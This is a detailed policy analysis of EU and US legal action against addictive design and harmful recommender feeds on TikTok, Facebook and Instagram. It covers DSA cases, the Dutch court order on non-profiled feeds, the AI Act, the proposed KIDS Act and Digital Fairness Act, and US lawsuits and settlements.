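The February preliminary finding concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The Commission thought constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them on "autopilot". SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission judged TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and its parental controls ineffective because parents need time and skill to set them up. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok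 told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

Addictive design and rabbit holes can harm the same person in different ways. The number of distressing videos that someone sees is the number of videos watched multiplied by the share that are distressing:

distressing videos seen = videos watched × distressing share

If a user watches 200 videos a day and 20% are about dieting, that is 40 dieting videos. A screen-time break that halved the total would cut this to 20, but a fifth of the feed would still be about dieting. Better recommendations that halved the share would also cut it to 20, but the user would spend as long on the app as before. Doing both would cut it to 10. The two cases may also overlap, because a feed that no longer selects videos for how long they hold people's attention would probably be easier to put down.

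In its July finding on TikTok, the Commission objected that adults could view the accounts of minors, according to ABC News' *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book* (2026). The finding has little to do with recommendations.

The Commission has also been investigating Meta since May 2024 over rabbit-hole effects on Facebook and Instagram. It had issued no preliminary finding against Meta on this when the TikTok case came out. Officials told The Record that other platforms push users into rabbit holes in similar ways and that they were "looking more widely beyond TikTok", but would not discuss any other company. They also said the TikTok case had directly inspired a clause on engagement signals in the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September.

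The case against Meta may be harder to prove. TikTok's main feed does not draw on a user's friends, so the recommender system selects nearly everything in it. Instagram and Facebook mix recommended posts with posts from followed accounts, so the published figures from Meta's study of unhappy teenagers did not show how much the recommender system had contributed. The Commission can demand that information from Meta's records, and could ask for the same information about the suggested posts that Joanna failed to get rid of.

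By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a final decision against either company on rabbit holes or addictive design. Meta's binding commitments of 30 November did not change its recommender systems.

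## Laws that let users switch profiling off or forbid it

The Commission has to show that TikTok managed a risk badly to win its case against the company, which takes years. EU law also has simpler rules. One gives users of the largest platforms a right to a feed without profiling. Others forbid companies to use certain data or exploit certain people, however carefully the companies have assessed the risks.

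### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Under Article 27(3), users must be able to select and change their preferred version at any time, with a control that is "directly and easily accessible" where the posts appear. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

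In response to Article 38, Meta offered a feed of posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Someone with Joanna's problem could use it to avoid Facebook's suggested posts, if she could find it and stay in it.

In April 2025 four civil-society organisations, Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF, complained on behalf of a user in Ireland that Meta had made it too hard to switch to a feed not based on profiling. They complained to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which supervises Meta because the company has its EU base in Dublin. Their *Complaint against Meta Platforms* describes checks of Facebook and Instagram in February 2024, July 2024 and March 2025. Reaching the chronological feed took four steps in Facebook's phone app, three on its website, where the link was labelled "Feeds", and two taps on Instagram. Neither platform remembered the choice,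 so the profiled feed returned when the user restarted the app.

The complaint concedes that the DSA does not explicitly require platforms to let users make the non-profiled feed their default. It derives the duty from Article 27(3), arguing that a right to "modify" a choice "at any time" would be pointless if the app had already undone the choice. Meta's apps switched back to the profiled feed without asking. The complaint points out that Article 25 lists even repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made as a practice on which the Commission may issue guidelines.

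This is a good argument, but the complaint is less convincing when it claims that such designs harm vulnerable users disproportionately. It cites a Commission study in which vulnerable users made inconsistent choices 50.89% of the time, against 47.24% for average users. The gap is small, and the high rate among average users is more worrying. The complaint also uses "vulnerable" to mean older people and those browsing in a foreign language, not people who are ill or frightened.

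### Bits of Freedom against Meta

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom took its demands directly to Meta instead of waiting for the Irish regulator, and began summary proceedings in Amsterdam when talks failed. Its argument was more about democracy than health. With a national election approaching, it said, public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why.

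The District Court of Amsterdam heard the case on 22 September 2025 and ruled on 2 October. According to DLA Piper (2025), the court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option easy to reach on the homepage, in Reels and in comments, and to keep a user's choice when the user moved around the app or reopened it. AFP's *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline* (2025) reports that the court found the existing design did not let people make "free and autonomous choices" about profiling. The court gave Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

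Meta said it fundamentally disagreed and appealed. The appeal court suspended enforcement, and Meta had until 31 December to comply (PONT Data&Privacy's *Voorlopig geen directe aanpassing van Facebook en Instagramtijdlijnen*). The election that had made the case urgent took place in October, before the remedy took effect. Meta changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026).

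On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million (MLex, *Meta faces higher penalty cap in Dutch ruling over non-profiled feeds*, 2026). Meta said it would continue to challenge the ruling (Reuters, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, 2026). The judgment concerns a preliminary injunction, so a court could still decide differently after a full trial. Bits of Freedom spent months using the apps to check whether Meta was obeying, and in August it published its account, *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026).

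The order covers only the Netherlands. A user in Belgium has the same right under the DSA but no injunction to enforce it. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can act more widely but has been slower. On 5 May 2026, more than a year after the complaint, it opened two formal investigations into Facebook and Instagram. According to its *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), they will examine whether users can easily select and change their feed, as Article 27(3) requires, and whether the interfaces manipulate users away from the non-profiled option, which Article 25(1) prohibits.

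Opening an investigation does not establish a breach. If the regulator finds one, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its turnover, which would be far more than the Dutch penalty. The regulator also linked the dispute to the subject of the earlier cases, the harm that recommender systems may do by repeatedly showing harmful content to users, especially young people.

### Do people switch, and what do they see?

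Szymielewicz says that few users choose the non-profiled feeds and that many who try them switch back, but she gives no figures. She attributes this to the poor quality of the alternatives, which are usually chronological or filled with popular content. She also cites the Knight-Georgetown Institute's warning that platforms can then claim that people prefer engagement-based ranking.

Few people may use non-personalised feeds because they like personalised ones, don't know there is an alternative, or find the alternative dull. Meta could help separate some of these explanations by reporting how many Dutch users selected the chronological feed in January 2026 and how many still had it six months later, alongside the same figures for a country where the app kept resetting users' choice. If use stayed low in the Netherlands even with a prominent and lasting control, hiding the option would be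 unlikely to explain it.

Even if few people use the right to switch profiling off, it can matter a great deal to them, but it does little for everybody else. In an invented example, distressing posts make up 30% of the profiled feeds of a group of anxious users and 6% of their non-profiled feeds. If 3% of the group switch profiling off, the average share of distressing posts across the group falls from 30% to 29.3%.

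The effect of switching profiling off on an individual user depends on the platform. On Facebook, the chronological feed drops the posts from strangers that made up Joanna's second recording. It keeps posts from accounts the user follows, and may show more of them. A girl might follow ten fitness influencers who each post six times a day, and 50 friends who each post every other day. In a feed ordered purely by time, 60 of every 85 posts (about 71%) would come from the influencers, while a ranked feed might at least space them out.

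TikTok's non-profiled version has to rely on something like general popularity. It would presumably still show some sad videos, since even brand-new accounts received them in Amnesty's French test, but watching one twice would no longer lead to more of them.

A more awkward problem with leaving the choice to users is that someone panicking about cancer is unlikely to look for a settings menu. A lasting setting helps because a person can choose it while calm and it will still apply during a later panic. This is a stronger reason for the Dutch order than saving users time.

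In September 2026 Australia's government was preparing a "digital duty of care" that would let users turn off recommendation algorithms based on profiling, and companies could be fined up to A$100 million, according to Geekweek Interia's *Koniec algorytmów w social mediach. Australia szykuje nowe prawo*. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said the aim was to give Australians more choice over what they see, and acknowledged that many of them enjoy the algorithm. The opposition warned of censorship and said the rules would be hard to enforce.

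The government had not decided whether users would have to opt out or would start with a non-personalised feed. This is probably the most important decision in the proposal, because if most people leave settings alone, an opt-out will change very little, while a non-personalised default will change nearly everyone's feed, including the feeds of people who were happy with what they had.

### The DSA's bans on some targeted adverts

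The DSA forbids two kinds of advertising based on profiling, even if the user agrees to it. Article 26(3) forbids online platforms to show adverts based on profiling that uses special-category data, such as data on health or sexuality. Article 28(2) forbids them to show adverts based on profiling with a user's personal data if they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

As written, the first ban covers much of what The Markup found on Facebook. A drug company could not lawfully use a label that recorded people's illness to target Europeans today. The ban is harder to apply to data that only hint at a condition. An interest in "oncology" comes close to health data when a platform uses it to find patients, but pausing on sad videos may indicate depression or just a liking for sad films. Sadness, loneliness and money trouble are not special categories, so an advertiser can still profit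 from them.

The larger gap is that the ban covers only paid promotion, because the DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform shows in return for payment for promoting it. The ban applies if a clinic pays Facebook to show an article about aneurysms to people whose health data suggest they are afraid of one. It does not apply if Facebook's recommender system selects the same article for the same people because they tend to click on such things, even though the article frightens them just as much.

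The distinction between adverts and recommendations has some logic. An advert has a buyer, a chosen audience and a record of the sale, so a regulator can ask who targeted whom and why. Extending the ban to every recommendation would also prohibit helpful ones. The GDPR still restricts how platforms use health data in recommendations, generally requiring explicit consent or another specific exception, but it is disputed whether a record of pauses and clicks is health data. For ordinary recommendations, the DSA relies on users' option to choose a feed without profiling and on the duties to assess and reduce risks that the Commission is enforcing against TikTok.

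### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act might fill the gap, because it applies whether or not anyone has paid. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities in a way that materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the Act's prohibitions that month, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

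A recommender system that learns from behaviour should qualify as an AI system, since the Act's definition includes software that infers how to generate recommendations. The first difficulty is that the vulnerability must be due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A 13-year-old on TikTok easily meets this condition because of age, but an adult's health anxiety would have to count as a disability.

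The Act uses the definition of disability in EU accessibility law, which covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments that, together with other barriers, hinder someone's full participation in society. An anxiety disorder that has kept a person from working or travelling for years could meet this definition. Three weeks of intense fear before a biopsy result almost certainly could not, although a feed might exploit that fear just as effectively.

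The third category also does little to help an anxious adult. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can include temporary conditions such as unemployment or heavy debt, but not loneliness, because anyone may experience it. The article mostly protects people who belong to a recognisable group, and largely excludes an otherwise secure person who is going through a bad month.

The system must also "exploit" the vulnerability. The company need not intend this, because the article covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. A platform therefore cannot defend an engagement-based feed by saying that nobody designed the software to look for frightened people. It could still argue that its system responds to everyone's pauses in the same way and makes no special use of an anxious person's. The counterargument is that the disorder causes the pauses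 and the system responds to them with more frightening posts. This counterargument seems stronger, though it would stretch the word "exploit" to cover a system that does not label users as having the disorder.

The feed must also materially distort what the person does; being upset is not enough. Joanna kept returning to Facebook to see whether her complaints had worked, and another user might book unnecessary scans or lose sleep searching for symptoms. A regulator would have to compare this behaviour with what the person would have done with a different feed, which neither Panoptykon study could do.

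Under the guidelines, significant harm can be psychological, and the relevant factors include how severe it is, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Small harms can also add up over time. One headline about an itchy armpit would not count, but months of such headlines might if they left an anxiety disorder measurably worse. Joanna said that Facebook made her anxiety worse, but nobody measured the change.

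Her case would therefore be arguable on disability and exploitation but weak on evidence of distortion and harm. A regulator could strengthen it by ordering Meta to hand over any experiments it had run on anxious users. The regulator would still have to prove much more than the DSA requires of the Commission in the TikTok case. The AI Act's ban looks most useful against a company that deliberately builds a product to find and pressure children, disabled people or debtors.

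### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would change the feed for everyone under 18. News coverage focused on the Act's minimum age of 15 for opening an account. Stephan Dreyer, a German media-law scholar, objects that the age limit is only a small part of a draft with more than 40 articles (Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*).

| Age | Access to social media and video platforms | Feed |
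|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account; from age 3, a parent may allow use of a children's video service through the parent's account | No personalisation or recommendations; one hour a day |
| 13–14 | A limited account that a parent sets up and controls | Rules for minors' recommendations; one hour a day |
| 15–17 | Their own account | Rules for minors' recommendations |

*EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes those rules, which are in Article 10, in detail. A recommender system would have to give most weight to what a minor has explicitly asked for. Recommendations based on implicit engagement signals, such as how long the minor watched a video, would be off by default. The platform could not use data collected outside its own service, so data from a tracking pixel on a clinic's website could no longer influence a teenager's recommendations.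 The platform would also have to avoid suggesting content that becomes risky when seen repeatedly.

The proposal would turn engagement signals off by default, but they could still be turned on, so descriptions of it as an outright ban go too far. A company that earns more with the signals on will be tempted to ask users to enable them, and experience with Meta's non-profiled feeds suggests that the design of that request will matter. Viewing time is plainly an implicit signal, but a company could argue that a child who likes a video about self-harm has stated a preference. Protection would then depend on the rule on repeated exposure.

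That rule would write the Commission's theory of the TikTok case into law. The proposal would also shift the burden of proof to platforms. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design".

The design duties would apply unless the platform had established that the user was over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). An adult who proved only that she was over 15 would presumably get a teenager's feed, with viewing time switched off, which someone like Joanna might prefer.

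Galissaire also shows that the Commission already recommends many of the proposed duties. In July 2025 it published guidelines on Article 28 of the DSA, which requires platforms to protect minors. It suggested that platforms adapt their recommender systems and disable features that encourage excessive use. The KIDS Act would make several of these measures compulsory, and the DSA's existing regulators would enforce them on social media. Galissaire warns that a single feature could then fall under several laws, so the authorities would have to coordinate.

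In November 2025 the European Parliament voted by 483 to 82, with 86 abstentions, for a resolution calling for a ban on engagement-based recommender systems for minors and a minimum age of 16 (European Parliament's *Protection of minors online* (2025)). The resolution had no legal force.

Not all supporters of safer feeds want the age limits. Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) that bans for teenagers are a quick fix that won't make platforms safe. She wants binding standards for users of every age, including feeds built on preferences that people have expressly signalled. There is also a slight tension between the two parts of the KIDS Act. If Article 10 made feeds safe for a 15-year-old, there would be less reason to keep a 14-year-old off them, though the Commission also worries about livestreams and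 contact with strangers.

The age checks would also affect adults. Platforms would have six months from the date the law applies to establish whether existing account holders are under 15, and would have to disable any account for which they could not do so. Adults who refuse to prove their age could therefore lose accounts they have had for years.

Companies can object to both Article 10 and the Commission's demands on TikTok on the grounds that a feed chosen without using data on viewing time would work badly for teenagers who rarely press buttons. That objection deserves testing on real feeds before the law takes effect.

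The proposal needs the agreement of the Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). In December 2026 it was still at an early stage, and the wording of Article 10 may well change.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Adults would get less from the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 to replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

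Its Article 17 deals with features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for returning every day. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered disabling attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience, which is essentially the industry's argument. Two months earlier, the Commission had proposed disabling them by default for minors.

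Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), one of the groups behind the complaint about Meta, compares the result to cookie banners. She fears that inconvenient controls will annoy people until someone proposes weakening the law. She also notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure is less useful than her comparison, because people who answer consultations and already favour action are a poor guide to public opinion. Turning off autoplay would also not change the ranking.

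Article 12 would extend the DSA's advertising bans beyond online platforms to other businesses, such as shops and game companies. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposal leaves out that ban, but it would prohibit some harmful personalised prices where a business is reasonably certain that the customer is vulnerable. A lender could therefore break this rule by charging a desperate person more because of a profile, but Article 12 would not stop it from using a profile to find that person.

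The proposed Article 5(3) is more promising for people in Joanna's position because it broadens the definition of vulnerability. Besides disability, age and credulity, it includes any "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. That could include a bereavement or a frightening diagnosis, and so cover many of the people whom the AI Act leaves out. Domínguez de Olazábal is less convinced, because exhaustion, loneliness and financial pressure can make someone easier to influence well before they impair judgement that badly.

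The new definition could matter for feeds because the proposal would also allow continued use of a service to count as a commercial decision, even when nobody buys anything. A regulator might then argue that it is unfair to keep a grieving person scrolling by showing them content about deaths. This would be a new use of consumer law, and a court might not accept it. The regulator would still have to show that the practice was unfair, which it would not have to do for the ten manipulative designs the proposal bans outright, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing.

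In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposed Act but think parts of it need clarification or substantial improvement. When the Commission published the proposal, neither the Parliament nor the member states had taken a position on it. If they adopt it, businesses will have 12 months to comply, and the Commission will be able to fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases.

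## Court cases and state laws in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems, as the DSA does in Europe. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care over design features that harm minors, but the House never voted on it. States responded with their own laws and lawsuits, and thousands of families and school districts also sued. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, blames this patchwork on Congress's inaction.

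Unlike the European Commission, an American plaintiff usually has to show that a company injured or deceived someone, and must first overcome two defences.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a video praising starvation, the parents of a girl harmed by it can try to sue that user, but generally not the platform. For years most courts applied this protection to recommendations too, because choosing and arranging other people's work has always been part of publishing.

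The First Amendment limits both the government's power to restrict speech and the damages that courts can award over it. Platforms argue that ranking posts is like a newspaper's choice of which letters to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the Supreme Court agreed that a platform expresses itself when it compiles users' posts according to its own standards. But the majority did not address feeds that respond solely to how users behave online. When Facebook shows someone a story about an aneurysm because she lingered on the last one, it is hard to say what view Facebook is expressing. Real feeds combine such predictions with the company's content rules, so the distinction may be hard to apply.

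The two defences are in tension, because a platform argues under Section 230 that the videos are someone else's speech and under the First Amendment that the feed is its own speech.

### Anderson v. TikTok

Nylah Anderson, a 10-year-old from Pennsylvania, died in December 2021 after trying the "Blackout Challenge", a dare in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother sued, saying TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on Nylah's "For You" feed. A district court dismissed the case under Section 230, but in August 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit allowed it to continue.

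The appeal judges reasoned that Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection of posts as its own expression, so the judges concluded that recommending the video was TikTok's own speech, even though a user had made it. They added that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

That distinction is useful for the cases in this field, but the reasoning has weaknesses. The court relied on *Moody* for a type of feed that the Supreme Court had declined to address in that case. Every publisher selects material, so Section 230 protects very little if selecting other people's material makes it the publisher's own speech. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking, in a case about a mass murderer whom the algorithm had allegedly helped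 to radicalise. The outcome may therefore depend on where a family sues. *Anderson* removes only one defence, and the family still has to prove that TikTok was at fault and that the recommendation caused the death.

### Suing over design

Most plaintiffs sue over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and weak age checks, which they say would harm a child regardless of what the posts were about. This lets them avoid the argument about whose speech a recommendation is.

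Judges have disagreed about whether the recommender system counts as one of these features. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases from Oakland, ruled in November 2023 that Section 230 barred claims over algorithms that promote addictive engagement, but allowed others, including claims over parental controls. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases in Los Angeles, let a broader negligence claim go ahead. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, judges and juries have begun to accept that neither defence covers platform design.

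Plaintiffs who argue that a platform's design is harmful regardless of the content it displays can't rely much on that content as evidence. Amnesty and CCDH focused on documenting the videos that reached a 13-year-old's account, which is the evidence these plaintiffs have to play down.

### The verdicts of March 2026

The first personal-injury trial concerned a young Californian woman whom the court called K.G.M. Snap and TikTok settled with her in January, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants (Silberling, 2026, *TikTok joins Snap to settle social media addiction lawsuit*). K.G.M. said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that the apps had contributed to her depression, poor body image and suicidal thoughts. The companies blamed other difficulties in her life.

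On 25 March the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. It awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta disagreed with the verdict, and Google said it would appeal.

The headline of Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) comes from campaigners' reaction. The $6 million award is tiny compared with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, which is about $6 million every 16 minutes. But this was a test case, and if 2,000 other plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $12 billion.

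Because of Section 230, the jurors were instructed to disregard the content of the posts and videos that K.G.M. saw. They could find that the apps' design had harmed her, but they did not decide whether Instagram had sent her posts about thin bodies because she disliked her own body.

A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had found that Meta broke New Mexico's consumer-protection law by misleading people about the safety of its platforms, and set penalties of $375 million. Much of that case concerned adults who approached children, so it is a poor guide to how feeds affect anxious teenagers. The state also argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a category that has included lead paint and contaminated water. Gettysburg Connection's *Two verdicts in two days* reports that the attorney general, Raúl Torrez, wanted the court to order changes to the algorithm, real age checks and an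 independent monitor. In August the court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people.

New Mexico has also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta, as Keller notes, but that was a data-privacy case arising from the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

Some of the most direct evidence on recommendations comes from state lawsuits against TikTok that did not reach a verdict. More than a dozen attorneys general sued the company in October 2024, and the "For You" algorithm was central to each lawsuit, according to Alabama Public Radio's *TikTok is designed to be addictive and causes harm* (2024). Kentucky's lawyers redacted their complaint so poorly that journalists could read the blacked-out parts. In one passage, a TikTok employee who had followed accounts devoted to pain and sadness reported that the feed turned negative within about 20 minutes. Amnesty's researchers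 had similar results when they ran accounts by hand. The employee's test is better evidence of what TikTok knew than of how often feeds turn negative, because only one person ran it and following such accounts is a stronger signal than watching a video.

School districts have also sued over the cost of dealing with pupils' problems. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal case of this kind before trial. *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech’s MDL Settlement* (May 2026) listed the next case, brought by the school district of Tucson, Arizona, for trial in January 2027.

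### The states' trial against Meta

In 2023, 29 states together sued Meta in federal court. They alleged that its recommendation algorithms used unpredictable rewards to keep teenagers scrolling, and that disturbing posts kept teenagers on the platforms longer. When the trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first. According to *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (Ruwitch, 2026), their central allegation was that Meta knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger. The states also alleged that Meta had illegally collected data from children under 13.

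A deception claim avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation, because the states could focus on the difference between what Meta knew and what it told the public. A company that has privately studied what unhappy teenagers see, as Meta did for body image, is more exposed to such a claim than one that has not. This could discourage companies from doing the research, which is a good reason for regulators to require it.

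Meta settled the case on 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict, and denied wrongdoing. By then the jury had heard two whistleblowers and the states' psychology expert, according to the Daily Journal, and Instagram's chief executive, Adam Mosseri, had only begun testifying. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Fortune (2026).

Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. It will owe about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable terms, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). The guaranteed $12 billion comes to $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Texas settled separately for $1 billion. The two deals together could cost Meta about $18 billion, according to *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over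 Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Florida is still litigating, and its attorney general accused the other states of settling for "peanuts".

### What the Meta settlement changes

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) went through the agreement clause by clause. The table sorts the main terms by whether they affect ranking or data.

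| Term | Effect on ranking or data |
|---|---|
| Teenagers can choose a feed of posts from friends and followed accounts, newest first | Changes ranking, but only for those who choose it |
| Meta keeps its filters for content on self-harm, eating disorders and other themes | Excludes some posts; mostly existing practice |
| Meta estimates every user's age | Meta collects more data |
| Meta may keep some data on under-13s to improve its age model | Meta can't use it for adverts or to optimise algorithms |
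| Two hours a day across both apps, no access from midnight to 6 a.m., pauses after 60 and 90 minutes | None; limits time |
| No like counts by default, no cosmetic-surgery filters | None; changes what posts look like |
| Parents who supervise an account see time spent, contacts and repeated searches about self-harm | None on ranking; parents receive more data |

Of the settlement's terms, only the optional feed changes how Meta orders posts, and the personalised feed remains the default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* welcomes the focus on design but warns that key engagement-maximising features, which it links to harm, remain on by default. If few teenagers choose the new feed, most will keep the ranking that the states complained about. The option must be no more than three taps or swipes away, an improvement on the four steps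 that the Irish complaint described in Facebook's phone app.

The time limits will reduce exposure for the heaviest users. Someone who spends three hours a day on Instagram will see about a third fewer posts of every kind, including distressing ones, while someone who spends 90 minutes will see much the same feed as before, with a pause in the middle. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the limit.

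The Center for Digital Democracy objects in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that the deal does not change the advertising business that makes attention valuable. Its title accurately describes the ranking terms. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, an American youth group, was more positive. He told Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that hidden like counts, fewer notifications and the option to turn off algorithmic feeds would help with compulsive use and social comparison.

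EFF objects mainly to the age checks, which require Meta to gather more information about everybody. The checks will also miss some teenagers, who could then lose the protections. Even after two years, the agreement allows the software to mistake up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. It sets no limit on how many adults the software may mistake for teenagers.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, which outside researchers have wanted for years. But the auditor will check compliance with the agreement, and none of the terms in the table limits how much of a feed one theme may fill. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit for people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

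### TikTok's settlement with Alabama

The Alabama Attorney General (2025) alleged in a complaint that TikTok's algorithm force-fed mature content to children. TikTok settled in September 2026, shortly before trial. Alabama receives $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* that 40 must do so.

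Keller found that TikTok's product commitments sometimes repeat Meta's wording but are weaker. She is also troubled that both companies' payments give states a financial reason to put pressure on others. Meta will reward states if its competitors accept similar rules, and TikTok will reward Alabama if other states settle. She knows of no precedent for Meta's arrangement. Meta defends it in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) by arguing that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. That is probably true of many teenagers, but Meta also has a commercial interest in not losing them to TikTok.

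In its other large American settlement of 2026, TikTok agreed in August to pay the Justice Department $400 million over claims that it had collected personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children's privacy* (Ortutay, 2026).

### New York's and California's laws on feeds

Two state laws address ranking directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in June 2024, and California's SB 976, passed that September, both forbid platforms to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both define the term in almost the same way, as a service, or part of one, that recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts based wholly or partly on information associated with the user or the user's device.

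Exceptions cover posts from accounts the user follows, search results, and settings such as language. A platform may also use information that doesn't concern the user's earlier viewing, as long as it doesn't keep that information linked to the user.

Under this definition, nobody has to measure whether a feed is addictive. It would cover a personalised feed of algebra lessons but not a list of the country's most popular videos, even if people found the list hard to stop watching. Regulators therefore don't have to judge which themes are dangerous to repeat, as the European Commission must. The definition also makes the laws blunt, because they apply to the guitar videos in a personalised feed as well as the dieting videos.

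A teenager's feed would change much as it does when a user switches off profiling under the DSA, except that the change would apply by default. But a parent who finds the new feed dull, or whose child keeps complaining about it, can consent to the old one.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law under the First Amendment. In September 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to block the limits on feeds. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works, so a trade group could not argue the point for all its members at once. The court did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

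Less than a year later, Meta agreed in its settlement with the states to hide like counts from teenagers. This is an example of Keller's argument that settlements let governments obtain what the First Amendment would stop them from requiring by law. Meta could give up its own right to object, but its users had no say in the settlement.

Meta accepted the court's invitation to sue for itself in November 2025. It argued that the restrictions on personalised feeds violate the First Amendment, and pointed out that California's own law describes social media as an important tool for communication (Meta, 2025). To win, Meta may have to explain in some detail what its ranking expresses. The more the system it describes simply predicts what each user will watch, the more that system resembles the type of feed on which the Supreme Court reserved judgement.

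The state laws will cover more teenagers in 2027. California's limits on personalised feeds have so far applied only to users whom a platform knows are minors. From 1 January 2027, a platform must either reasonably determine that a user is an adult or get a parent's consent before providing a personalised feed. New York issued its final rules in August 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The state's act takes effect 180 days later, in early 2027.
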